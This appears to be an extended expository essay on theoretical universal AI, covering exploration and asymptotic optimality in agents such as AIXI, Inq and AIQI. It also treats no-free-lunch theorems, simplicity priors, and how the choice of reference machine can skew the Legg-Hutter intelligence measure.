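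This balance depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Lattimore and Hutter also considered discounts of $1/(k(k+1))$, which, like the $1/i^2$ rule, make an agent look ahead in proportion to its age. At cycle 1,000, such an agent might have to test something for another 1,000 cycles to find out whether it brings more reward. Repeatedly running tests that long keeps lowering the agent's lifetime average reward, but if it stops testing, it can miss a better reward. Under these discounts, no deterministic agent is even weakly asymptotically optimal.

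### Why AIXI falls short

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but not necessarily the results of actions it never tries. The agent with two buttons fails in the same way, since it predicts the results of pressing the safe button perfectly but has stopped collecting evidence about the other one.

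Genewein and colleagues say that AIXI handles exploration implicitly, because it explores whenever it expects the information to lead to more reward. Leike and Hutter say that a discounting agent of this kind doesn't have enough time to explore, so it keeps the biases of its prior. These descriptions are compatible, because giving up on the second button is the right decision for maximizing expected reward under the agent's prior but the wrong one for eventually acting optimally in every environment the agent considers possible.

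BayesExp, an agent from later work by Lattimore and Hutter, adds bursts of exploration to a Bayesian agent. It explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which falls over time. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, 2016) analyses another agent with this property. That agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then draws again. If it wrongly believes that a very large reward is available, it eventually acts on this belief and discovers the mistake.

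### How chance gets round the impossibility proof

In 2015, Leike and Hutter listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible. But the proof with "up" and "down" works only because a deterministic agent's last long run of downs comes at a fixed time. An agent that acts partly at random can keep exploring forever while its chance of exploring falls to zero. For example, an agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ explores infinitely often.

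That schedule alone isn't enough. If the agent chose each "down" independently with probability $1/t$, the probability of six in a row would be about $1/t^6$, and the agent would almost certainly stop producing such runs at some point. In some environments, certain features can also be observed only at moments that become extremely rare. Exploration therefore has to depend on what the agent still has to learn.

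*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent called Inq, built on this principle. For each number of steps, Inq finds the "expedition" that it expects to change its beliefs the most. The more it expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to take that expedition's next step, up to a maximum probability that is lower for longer expeditions. Inq may abandon an expedition at any step, because being locked into long ones would keep lowering its value. When it isn't exploring, it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

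Inq's starting weights fall slightly faster than $2^{-K}$, so the total amount it can expect to learn is finite. Its chance of exploring therefore falls to zero, and by then its predictions are accurate even for actions it rarely takes. Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments with probability 1, if its horizon is bounded. They tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can achieve this.

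Inq is not computable, but an approximation was tested in small grid worlds where one cell gave a reward three quarters of the time. On a 10-by-10 grid, it did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling, the method Leike analysed. On a 20-by-20 grid, it matched BayesExp and beat Thompson sampling, probably because the Thompson agent moved at random whenever its model placed the reward too far away to plan for.

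### An agent without a model of the world

AIXI, BayesExp and Inq all predict what the environment will do. Many practical reinforcement learning systems are *model-free*, meaning they skip this step and learn directly how much reward tends to follow each action. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents AIQI, or "Universal AI with Q-Induction", the first model-free agent proven to be near-optimal in general environments.

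AIQI predicts its own future reward for each available action, using a weighted mixture of predictors. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but acts at random at a fixed rate. A prediction about the next 100 steps can be checked only 100 steps later, so AIQI cannot record the outcome of every action immediately. It inserts outcomes into its history at regular intervals, far enough apart that each one is known in time, and uses a separate predictor for each possible position of the intervals.

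Kim and Lee prove that, for any margin chosen in advance, AIQI's value eventually stays within that margin of the best possible value from its position. Its value in the mixture $\xi$, the quantity AIXI maximises, also comes within that margin of the best possible. For a margin of 0.1 and a discount of 0.95, an agent that predicts 149 steps of reward, rounds to multiples of 1/2,000 and acts at random once in 2,000 cycles meets their conditions.

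The proof assumes that the mixture includes the correct predictor. This condition is hard to meet because the correct predictor depends on AIQI's behaviour, which itself depends on the mixture. Kim and Lee meet it with a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. The main proof also assumes a constant discount factor, but Kim and Lee extend it to discounts that shrink faster.

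Like the other guarantees, this one sets no time limit. In the environment where choosing "down" six times in a row unlocks a reward, AIQI with these settings would choose "down" by chance once in 4,000 cycles. If nothing else led it to choose "down", it would need about $4 \times 10^{21}$ cycles on average to get the reward.

AIQI also lacks one of AIXI's strengths. If another agent produced the history, AIQI learns how much reward followed each action under that agent's control, which can mislead it about what it could achieve itself. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail to be self-optimising even in a class of environments where a self-optimising agent exists. They also add random exploration to Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts both the environment and its own behaviour, to repair an earlier proof of its optimality.

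### The danger of trying everything

All these results compare an agent with the best it could do from its present position, so none of them rules out an agent that ruins that position. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledged that an agent that walked into an inescapable "hell" would count as optimal. Cohen and colleagues gave the example of an agent that destroys itself on the first step and gets no reward afterwards.

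The problem disappears if the agent can undo its mistakes quickly enough. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that in such *recoverable* environments, an asymptotically optimal agent's total loss, compared with an agent that acts optimally from the start, grows more slowly than time, so its average loss per cycle shrinks to zero. With a constant discount factor, however, recovery must keep getting faster over time, which few environments would allow.

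In a 2020 paper, Cohen and colleagues proved that asymptotic optimality leads to disaster in dangerous environments. Suppose a strongly asymptotically optimal agent tried some course of action only finitely many times. Then there is a computable environment that matches its experience exactly, but in which one more attempt would bring the maximum reward forever. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it must repeat every computable course of action infinitely often, in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

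Some of those courses of action may be deadly. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%, and its chance of surviving endless attempts is zero. By the theorem, any event, including the agent's destruction, either happens or becomes permanently out of reach. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer reach its own destruction, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its freedom of action to get into that state.

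The proof assumes that the real environment never offers near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that had found such a reward could stop exploring. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq explore enough that the conclusion holds for them even without this assumption, though the conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents. The later agent AIQI faces the same danger because it acts at random at a fixed rate. If one of two buttons is always deadly, an agent that presses it by chance once every 4,000 cycles on average has about a 5% chance of surviving 12,000 cycles.

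One of the three researchers had wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. Cohen and colleagues therefore regard AIXI's tendency to stop exploring as reasonable. This seems right for an agent with good reason to think a test is dangerous, but the agent with two buttons also stops exploring when the only risk is losing half a point.

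Cohen and colleagues propose an alternative called Mentee, an agent that never explores on its own. When it expects to learn a lot, it is more likely to let a mentor, such as a human, choose the action. If its horizon is bounded and its starting hypotheses include the mentor's true policy, Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of asking for help falls to zero. The mentor must be safe but doesn't have to be an expert. They prefer this to having a human veto dangerous actions, because people may avoid a complicated and deadly sequence of actions only because they never think of it, and may not recognise the danger when an agent begins one.

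## Why the average over environments must be weighted

AIXI gets the highest score because the score uses the same weights that AIXI plans with. If every possible environment had equal weight, AIXI would do no better than an agent that acts at random. This follows from the no free lunch theorem for search and learning, which also limits any measure of intelligence based on an average.

### What the theorem assumes

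*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves the theorem for search problems. A search problem has a finite set of points, each with a hidden value from a finite list, and a search method looks up one value at a time. An example is testing mixtures of chemicals to find the best drug.

The theorem averages over every possible way of assigning values to points, weighting each equally. A method can use everything it has seen, but looking up the same point again doesn't count as a new step. Performance can be any function of the values the method finds, but it can't depend on computing time. All methods then have the same average performance. If the goal is to find the highest value, a method that always moves towards lower values does as well on average as one that moves towards higher values.

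### Sixty-four reward tables

A small example shows why the same thing happens to agents. Suppose an agent acts twice, choosing left or right each time, and gets a reward of 0 or 1 after each action. We can write any deterministic environment of this kind as a table with six entries, two for the possible first actions and four for the possible pairs of actions. Each entry is 0 or 1, so there are $2^6 = 64$ tables.

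The entry for the agent's first action is 1 in half of the tables, so the first reward averages 0.5. The second action can depend on the first reward, but it always leads to an entry that the agent hasn't seen. For every table with a 1 in that entry, another has a 0 there and is otherwise identical. The agent behaves the same way in both, so the second reward also averages 0.5. Every agent therefore averages 1 point out of 2. The argument works for any number of steps, because each action leads to an entry that the agent hasn't used before.

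Two of the 64 tables are completely regular. In one, left always pays and right never does, and in the other it is the reverse. Suppose we give these two tables a quarter of the weight each and spread the remaining half evenly over all 64. Here is how three agents do if they all start by going left:

| Agent | Left always pays | Right always pays | Even average over 64 tables | Weighted average |
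|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Switches after a failure | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Switches after a success | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |

The second agent now comes first because it learns from its first reward, which is informative in the regular tables. We could instead have given the extra weight to the two tables in which the rewarded side changes between the first step and the second. The agent that switches after a success would then average 1.25, and the one that switches after a failure would average 0.75. Equal weights give every agent the same average, so any ranking comes from the choice of weights.

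### Uneven weights are not enough

Some uneven weights also give every agent the same score. Suppose all the weight is split equally among the six tables that contain a single 1. Whatever an agent does, each of its actions has a one in six chance of finding the 1, so every agent averages 1/3.

*Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, shows that all search methods perform equally well on average, however performance is measured, if and only if moving the same values to different points never changes a problem's weight. It also shows that very few sets of problems have this symmetry, and that the problems people face in practice probably don't.

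Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that the theorems don't recommend equal weights. For Wolpert, the main lesson is that a method's performance depends on how well it matches the actual distribution of problems. Knowing that real problems are unevenly distributed doesn't tell us which method to use, just as unevenness alone didn't tell us which of the three agents would win.

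Wolpert's example is cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing whichever method best predicts data it hasn't seen. Suppose one scientist does this and another always chooses the method that predicts worst. Averaged evenly over all possible problems, the two do equally well on new data. No one would work the second way, but Wolpert says no one has managed to formally state the assumption about the world that makes it a bad idea.

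### Hibbard's finite model

In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) first replaced the environments in Legg and Hutter's measure with finite state machines, then applied the theorem. Each machine has a fixed number of internal states, and its current state and the agent's action determine the next state, the observation and the reward. The test includes all machines with a number of states between a lower and an upper limit, and machines of the same size have equal weight.

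The test can run longer on larger machines, which Hibbard wanted because complex environments take longer to learn. If all environments spread their rewards over time in the same way, even the best agents would get almost nothing from very complex ones, because most of the reward would be gone before the agents had learned what to do.

Hibbard proved that if no machine can return to an earlier state, all agents get the same score, the average of the possible rewards. The proof pairs up machines that differ in a single reward, as we did with the tables.

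The condition about earlier states is essential. In a machine with only one state, each action always gives the same reward. There are four such machines, since left and right can each give 0 or 1. Over two steps, the agent that switches after a failure averages 1.25 on these machines, and the agent that never switches averages 1. Giving machines equal weight can give behaviours very unequal weight. These four equally weighted machines correspond to only four of the 64 tables, so the other 60 tables have no weight.

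Hibbard argues that the physical universe meets the condition, because irreversible processes keep it from ever returning to exactly the same state. People can still learn, since they recognise situations that are similar to earlier ones. But if all such machines are weighted equally, similarity doesn't help predict what happens next. Hibbard concludes that the weights must make it possible to predict the future from the past, and suggests writing the environments as programs of limited length in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations. In short programs of this kind, similar actions would usually have similar results.

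### The case for favouring simplicity

Legg and Hutter's weights also make past observations evidence about the future, because a world that keeps following the same rule usually has a shorter program than one that suddenly changes. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) defend this kind of weighting against people who cite the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that there are no general-purpose algorithms. They point out that if all sequences of sky colours were equally likely, green would be as likely as blue tomorrow, even after a thousand years of blue skies. They prefer weights based on program length, which favour structured problems without favouring any particular type of structure.

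With such weights, they prove, some algorithm can label unseen objects better than chance. They call this result "extremely weak", and it doesn't say how much better. Their other main result is more informative. It concerns an algorithm that finds the simplest rule consistent with some labelled examples and applies it to everything else. If the objects themselves are simple and only a small share of a large collection has labels, the error rate is at most about twice the rule's complexity divided by the number of examples. For a 1,000-bit rule and 100,000 examples, that is about 2%. (No computer can run this algorithm exactly, because it needs Kolmogorov complexity.)

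The examples also have to be varied. Take the sixteen four-digit binary strings from 0000 to 1111, and label each one with its first digit. An algorithm given only the first eight strings and their labels sees eight zeros. The simplest rule that fits is that every label is 0, which is wrong for all the remaining strings. If coin tosses decide which labels the algorithm sees, it will very probably find the right rule. An agent's own actions determine what it sees, so AIXI can stop exploring and never get the examples it needs.

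None of this shows that real problems are simple. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence in real datasets in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. Nearly all randomly labelled datasets are incompressible, so an even average over datasets is mostly an average over noise. For most of the real datasets tested, however, a trained neural network could compress the labels to well below the size of a plain list, even when the compressed file included the network and the decoding program.

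Researchers also turned each row of data tables on subjects such as airline delays into an image, with one pixel per feature, and trained image-recognition networks on the results. The networks did well, although the images had no meaningful spatial structure. The language model GPT-3 gave number sequences exponentially lower probability as the shortest formula for them got longer. Even untrained language models with random parameters were biased toward simple, repetitive sequences. According to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), a bias toward simplicity does no better than chance on average over all possible targets, but it does beat chance when the target is fairly simple.

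This is good evidence that a preference for simplicity suits the data people collect, but weaker evidence for Legg and Hutter's exact weights. The formulas in the GPT-3 experiment used only three arithmetic operations, which can express far less than a universal computer can, and none of these systems had to choose actions that affected what they saw next.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption behind the theorem absurd for any real situation, because it would make general intelligence futile. Some have tried to refute the theorem with algorithmic information theory, and Wolpert replies that this work "simply makes an assumption for a particular prior". He is right about the logic, since the theorem is true whatever weights one chooses. But Legg and Hutter only need a reason to prefer their weights to others, and the observed regularity of the world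 is one, even though it can't be proved without assumptions.

### Simple problems can still be hard

Weighting by simplicity helps less with search than with prediction. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) proved in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* that some search methods beat others under these weights if there are enough points to search. But the advantage is surprisingly small.

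The trouble comes from problems in which one point has the value 1 and all the others have 0, like a needle in a haystack. With 1,000 points, a program only has to describe this type of problem and give the needle's position, which takes about ten bits. If every position is equally likely, any method needs 500.5 lookups on average, because the zeros say nothing about where the needle is. (The six tables with a single 1 are a tiny version of this.)

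Needle problems are simple enough to have a noticeable total weight, so the average time to find the highest value grows in proportion to the number of points for every method, even those no computer can run. Everitt and colleagues warn against making too much of this, because the constant of proportionality may be tiny, perhaps around $2^{-100}$. Still, an agent in Legg and Hutter's environments has to search as well as predict, and it can't use Occam's razor to locate a needle.

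### Should harder environments count for more?

Hibbard had a more basic objection to favouring short programs. Preferring a short program makes sense when the program is an answer, such as a scientist's explanation of some data. But the programs in an intelligence test are questions, and longer questions tend to be harder, so perhaps they should count for more. Reviewers discouraged this point, but Hibbard kept it in the conference version of the paper.

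In the extended version, Hibbard answers that the weights must eventually approach zero, because their total is finite. For example, if the total is 1, at most 100 environments can have a weight of 0.01 or more. But the weights could rise with program length up to a million bits before falling toward zero. Hibbard's own model has a maximum size, so it can give the largest machines the most weight.

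Hibbard's *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011) replaces the average with a hierarchy of environments. In each round of a guessing game, the agent and the environment each choose 0 or 1, and the agent wins if the choices match. The agent passes an environment if it wins every round from some point on, so it can still pass after making mistakes while learning. In the version with finite state machines, level $m$ contains every environment with at most $m$ states. An agent's intelligence is the highest level at which it passes all the environments. Between two agents at the same level, the one that stops making mistakes sooner ranks higher.

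An environment with one state can react only to the agent's previous choice, so there are four of them: one always plays 0, one always plays 1, one copies the agent's previous choice and one plays the opposite of it. An agent that always guesses 0 never beats the environment that always plays 1, so its intelligence is 0. Another agent could list the four environments in this order and always guess the next move of the first one that fits the play so far. It makes at most two mistakes, in rounds 1 and 3 against the last environment. With longer lists, the same method can reach any level of intelligence.

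Another version of the hierarchy limits the environments' computing time instead of their number of states. Its central idea is to rate an agent by how fast the running times of its defeated opponents grow. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) endorses this idea but calls Hibbard's way of measuring that growth somewhat arbitrary and surveys alternatives.

The hierarchy gives harder environments the importance that Hibbard wanted. However, an agent that passes every environment with up to a thousand states except the one that always plays 1 would still have an intelligence of 0. The designer also has to choose the game and the order of the levels instead of choosing weights.

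*Intelligence via ultrafilters*, by Samuel Alexander, avoids averages in a different way. It counts each environment as one vote for the agent that earns more reward in it, however small the lead. A rule called an ultrafilter specifies which sets of environments are large enough to win the vote. In the versions that interest Alexander, no finite set can win, so an agent's results in any finite number of environments don't affect the outcome. Mathematicians can prove that such rules exist but can't give an example of one.

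### How many environments decide the score

For any chosen margin of error, a finite set of environments is enough to determine Legg and Hutter's score. Alexander's cut-off of 100 bits is harder to justify, because long programs have small weights but are so numerous that their combined weight may still matter.

To see how much this matters, we can extend the reward tables from two steps to 19. Each table then has 1,048,574 entries. Suppose a 60-bit instruction tells the reference machine to read the bits that follow as a table of this size, with the rewards scaled so that they never add up to more than 1. A single table has a weight of about $2^{-1{,}048{,}634}$ if it has no shorter program. But there are $2^{1{,}048{,}574}$ tables, so together they weigh at least

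$$2^{1{,}048{,}574} \times 2^{-1{,}048{,}634} = 2^{-60}.$$

That is as much weight as one environment with a 60-bit program has, even though almost none of the tables has a program of 100 bits or less. Tables of other sizes add more weight. The total weight of environments whose programs are longer than 100 bits is therefore far greater than $2^{-100}$, which is roughly the weight of a single environment with a program of about that length.

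The figure of 100 bits also fails on some machines. We can adapt a construction of Hibbard's and require every program to start with 100 extra zeros. This raises all complexities by 100 bits and shrinks all scores by the same factor, so the ranking of agents doesn't change. But no environment then has a complexity of 100 bits or less, so none of an agent's score comes from environments that simple.

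Part of Alexander's point still holds because of the no free lunch theorem. If all the 19-step tables had equal weight, every agent would collect half of the available reward on average, so the tables would not affect the ranking. Long programs affect the ranking only to the extent that their weights differ and some agents can take advantage of the differences. So short programs may matter more for the ranking than their share of the total weight suggests.

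No program can find a safe cut-off for every margin. If one could, a short instruction could make the reference machine compute the cut-off for some tiny margin, then read slightly more arbitrary bits than the cut-off as the description of an environment. Together, these environments would weigh about as much as a single environment whose program is that instruction. For a small enough margin, this is more weight than the cut-off was supposed to leave out.

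A finite number of environments can still be huge. Up to $2^{100}$ environments, or about $10^{30}$, could have programs of at most 100 bits. Testing an agent in that many at a billion per second would take 40 trillion years.

The weighting weakens the idea that the score measures performance everywhere. Suppose the environments outside some finite set have a total weight of 0.001. An agent that does as well as AIXI inside the set and gets no reward anywhere else is still within 0.001 of the highest possible score, although it fails in all but finitely many environments. Hibbard adds that a few lucky early choices in simple environments could give a less intelligent agent a lead that a more intelligent agent might never overcome in difficult ones.

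If a weighted average over infinitely many environments has a finite total weight, some finite set of environments carries all but at most 0.001 of that weight. This is true even if the weights favour complex environments. An agent that improves in one environment, however complex, and gets no worse in any other still raises its score. But if two agents' scores differ by more than 0.001 inside the finite set, their performance outside it can't change which one ranks higher.

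## How the choice of reference machine changes the ranking

The reference machine determines which environments get the most weight. By the invariance theorem, changing the machine changes each environment's complexity by at most a constant number of bits, and so changes its weight by at most a constant factor. If two machines can each imitate the other with an interpreter of $c$ bits, switching machines can multiply or divide an environment's weight by up to $2^c$. An agent that leads on one machine is therefore guaranteed to lead on the other only if its score is more than $2^{2c}$ times its rival's. With ten-bit interpreters that factor is about a million, and real interpreters are much longer.

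A one-bit difference in description length can reverse the ranking of two closely ranked agents. Suppose the environment with the good door on the left takes 100 bits to describe on one machine and the environment with the good door on the right takes 101, while on another machine the lengths are the other way round. Two agents that differ only in which door they choose will swap places when the machine changes.

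### Why prediction survives a bad machine

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* shows how much the probability of printing a given string can differ between two universal machines. Let $s$ be the record of a million coin tosses. An ordinary machine almost certainly has no short program for $s$, so its chance of printing $s$ from random input is about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. A bad machine could print $s$ whenever the first bit of its input is 0, and otherwise run the remaining bits as a program for the ordinary machine. This machine is still universal, but it prints $s$ at least half the time.

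A predictor that uses the bad machine first predicts $s$. If the real sequence is all zeros, the predictor makes one mistake, at the first 1 in $s$. The 0 it sees there rules out the program for $s$, and from then on it does as well as a predictor that uses the ordinary machine. Leike and Hutter explain that, in general, Solomonoff's method makes at most a fixed multiple of $K(x)$ mistakes on a computable binary sequence $x$, so changing the machine adds at most a constant number of mistakes.

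The predictor recovers from a poor choice of reference machine because it sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If its reference machine leads it to believe that some action is disastrous, it avoids that action and never sees evidence against the belief. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can have no invariance theorem, and they construct two bad priors to prove it.

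### A machine that makes every action equal

The *indifference prior* is for an agent whose goal depends only on its first $m$ rewards. Suppose the agent has two actions, left and right. On the new machine, every program must begin with a key of $m$ bits, one for each step. At each step where the key bit is 1, the machine swaps left and right before passing the agent's action to the rest of the program.

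All keys have equal weight, so for every world that rewards left at the first step, there is an equally weighted world that rewards right and is otherwise the same. Each step uses a new bit of the key, so the agent can't learn anything about the next step from earlier ones. Every plan therefore has the same expected reward, and all agents get the same score. They also tie in an unweighted average over the 64 reward tables, but this machine still gives more weight to shorter programs.

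Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural. It has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and it must be rebuilt if the agent's lifetime increases. Prediction has a similar weakness, since a limit of $K(x)$ mistakes guarantees little about the first $m$ symbols if the shortest program for $x$ is longer than $m$ bits.

### A machine that makes AIXI obey

The *dogmatic prior* works for agents that live forever. Choose any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish. Then define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like the usual mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it. The new prior combines the two:

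$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the weights are 0.5 and 0.005, so the threatening environment has $0.5/0.505 \approx 0.99$ of the total weight. While the agent obeys, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same probability to everything it sees, so this share stays at 0.99 even after a million steps.

Before each action, AIXI compares obeying with departing. If it departs, it expects nothing from $\nu$ and at most 1 from $\xi$:

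$$\text{value of departing} \;\le\; 0.9901 \times 0 + 0.0099 \times 1 \;=\; 0.0099.$$

If AIXI obeys, it can expect at least what $\pi$ would earn in $\xi$ from that point on. It obeys as long as that is more than 0.01, so it would risk disobeying only when the prospects under $\pi$ are very poor. While it obeys, it doesn't test the threat, so it never finds out that the threat is empty.

Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of zeros and ones, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess, and $\pi$ gets one guess in three right. An AIXI with this dogma earns an average of 1/3 per guess, while an agent that tosses a coin earns 1/2. AIXI still learns to predict its own poor results accurately. If AIXI had to choose among slot machines instead, a dogma could keep it at any machine that sometimes pays.

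*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the dogmatic prior as a notable example of how AIXI can fail to converge on optimal behaviour. Genewein and colleagues, however, describe the universal prior as "not an arbitrary choice" but one with a mathematical motivation from first principles. Those principles are a reason to favour short programs, but they leave open which machine runs the programs, and that choice can make the prior dogmatic.

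### What happens to the scores

AIXI is guaranteed the highest score only if it plans with the same reference machine that the measure uses. Leike and Hutter show that with a different machine, AIXI can score close to the minimum. Some computable policy scores that low, since it can store the worst agent's early actions in a table. If AIXI's machine gives it a dogma for this policy, with a small enough $\varepsilon$, AIXI will follow the policy until almost no discounted reward is left, and so will also score close to the minimum.

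An ordinary AIXI can score badly because of the reference machine used in the measure. Given AIXI's first action, we can choose a machine that gives 99% of the weight to an environment where that action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

Any computable policy, even doing nothing, can also come as close as we like to the highest possible score on some machine. In Leike and Hutter's proof, the machine is dogmatic about doing nothing, so AIXI does nothing for a very long time. The idle agent's score does not rise, but the highest possible score falls to its level. We can also raise the idle agent's score directly, to at least 0.99, with a machine that puts 99% of the weight on an environment that gives the full reward for as long as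 the agent does nothing.

A rigged measure can also fail to distinguish degrees of intelligence. If a two-door environment has a weight of 0.999, an agent that picks the good door scores above 0.999 and an agent that picks the bad one scores below 0.001. No deterministic agent scores in between, so the measure becomes a pass-or-fail test of one action. Leike and Hutter consider only deterministic agents here, but Legg and Hutter's original definition also allows agents that act at random, and one that tosses a coin for its first action would score about 0.5.

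### The search for a natural machine

An obvious reply is that nobody would choose such machines. Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could change the ranking, and suggested limiting the machine's complexity, for example its number of states and symbols. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents, and thought the ranking of their simple agents was not very sensitive to it either, but they proved neither claim.

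In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness accept that there is no canonical universal machine and that the choice can significantly affect a test. A machine resembling the programming language Lisp would favour environments that can be described compactly using lists, while one resembling Prolog would favour those with logical rules. A very complex machine could make bizarre environments the most likely, or it could imitate the real world, so that each problem's weight reflected the chance of meeting it in reality.

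Legg and Veness also say that AIXI will score highly on any machine if agents can train on sample environments before the test. Training would probably solve the problem of the rigged first action, since AIXI could learn from the samples that this action goes badly. But a dogmatic AIXI would follow its policy during training too, as long as it expected more than 0.01 from doing so.

Müller tried to define a natural machine mathematically. The bad machine that prints $s$ can imitate the ordinary one using one extra bit, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the bad one. Perhaps unnatural machines are always hard to imitate. To use this idea, Müller starts with any universal machine and feeds it a random bit. After reading the bit, it behaves like some other machine, which then receives the next random bit, and so on. If one of the two possible bits would lead to a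 machine that isn't universal, the process takes the other. If this random walk eventually visited each machine a stable share of the time, those shares would be natural weights for the machines.

But no stable shares exist, because a walk can enter an endless chain of machines and never leave. Müller constructed such a chain, in which each machine imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1. The chain resembles a computer virus, since each machine mostly imitates slightly modified copies of itself.

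A second proof reveals a deeper obstacle, which is that outputs can be renamed. If we rename a machine's outputs by some computable rule, we get another machine, and the renamed machines imitate one another exactly as the originals did. Weights based on imitation alone must therefore give an output and its new name the same probability. Since there are infinitely many possible names, infinitely many outputs would need the same probability, which could only be zero. Some smaller families of machines do have stable shares, but renaming turns any such family into another that could equally be called the natural one.

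The same ambiguity arises in describing physical objects. A description of a gas could list the particles' positions before or after their velocities, and one order may give a shorter description than the other. Müller concludes that all attempts to eliminate the dependence on a machine must fail. This is an argument about future attempts, not a theorem, but it's hard to see how a purely mathematical criterion would avoid the problem.

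Averaging over all universal machines doesn't avoid the problem of choosing a reference machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that such averages produce the same class of priors as single machines. Someone still has to choose how much weight to give each machine, and a bad choice can produce any of the bad priors that a single machine can.

Another proposal is to accept a machine only if it and some trusted machine can imitate each other with short interpreters. This would exclude the machine that prints $s$. It would also exclude the indifference machine for a long-lived agent, because that machine may need $m$ bits to imitate the original. The dogmatic machine is harder to exclude because, according to Leike and Hutter's bounds, it needs only 7 bits to imitate the original when $\varepsilon = 0.01$. In the other direction, the interpreter must describe the original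 machine, the policy and $\varepsilon$, which takes few extra bits if the policy is to do nothing. A limit strict enough to exclude this machine would probably exclude most ordinary programming languages too. Leike and Hutter add that someone would still have to choose the trusted machine.

### Symmetry between reward and punishment

We can also ask for a machine without certain biases. In Legg and Veness's version of the measure, the first bit of each program determines whether to reverse all the rewards, so every environment is as likely as the same environment with its rewards reversed. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, by Alexander and Hutter, makes any universal machine symmetric in this way by requiring every program to start with one of two keywords, one for normal rewards and one for reversed rewards. Alexander and Hutter offer symmetry as an answer to Leike and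 Hutter's question about what other properties a machine should have. Symmetry narrows the choice of machine but can't single one out, because any universal machine can be made symmetric.

Rigging the first action doesn't work on a symmetric machine, because the rigged environment and its mirror image cancel. But we can still rig the machine with an environment that opens with a reward of 0.01, which becomes −0.01 in the mirror image, so that agents can tell the two apart. Suppose AIXI, planning with some other machine, responds to the opening reward with action $a$. The environment then gives a reward of 0 for $a$ and 0.99 for any other action, and the mirror image gives the negatives of these rewards.

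An agent that avoids $a$ after the reward and takes it after the punishment collects 1 in the first environment and −0.01 in the second. AIXI collects 0.01 in the first and at best −0.01 in the second. If the machine gives each environment nearly half its weight, the first agent scores about 0.5 and AIXI scores about 0 or less.

The same method can make a machine's weights independent of the names of actions or observations. A few such requirements are easy to meet together, but requiring symmetry under every renaming would bring back Müller's problem of infinitely many equal weights.

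Alexander and Hutter also suggest that dependence on the machine could be useful, because there may be many kinds of intelligence. Someone who wanted to measure intelligence at chess could choose a machine on which chess environments have the shortest programs.

### Comparing agents by vote

Samuel Alexander's *Intelligence via ultrafilters* gives dependence on a reference machine as one of two reasons for seeking an alternative. In his system, each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, and program length plays no part. By Arrow's theorem, however, if there are finitely many voters and at least three options (here "A is more intelligent", "B is more intelligent" and "they are equal"), any voting rule that meets two modest conditions makes one voter a dictator.

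Ranking agents by their reward in a single deterministic environment would work badly, because for any agent, another that blindly repeats the same list of actions would earn the same reward there. If infinitely many environments vote on the ranking, ultrafilters provide voting rules under which no single environment decides the result. The resulting rankings are consistent, in that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

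The drawback of Alexander's ultrafilter is that whenever we divide the environments into two groups, only one group affects the ranking. Suppose we divide them by whether the first observation is an even or an odd number. If only the even group counts, an agent that excels there and fails in every odd environment ranks level with an agent that excels in both. With another ultrafilter, only the odd group counts. Alexander accepts that different ultrafilters can rank agents differently, and suggests that they might measure different types of intelligence. But this replaces one arbitrary choice with another that is harder to inspect, because nobody can write down an ultrafilter of the kind he needs, while anyone can write down a reference machine.

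### Is the fault in separating mind from body?

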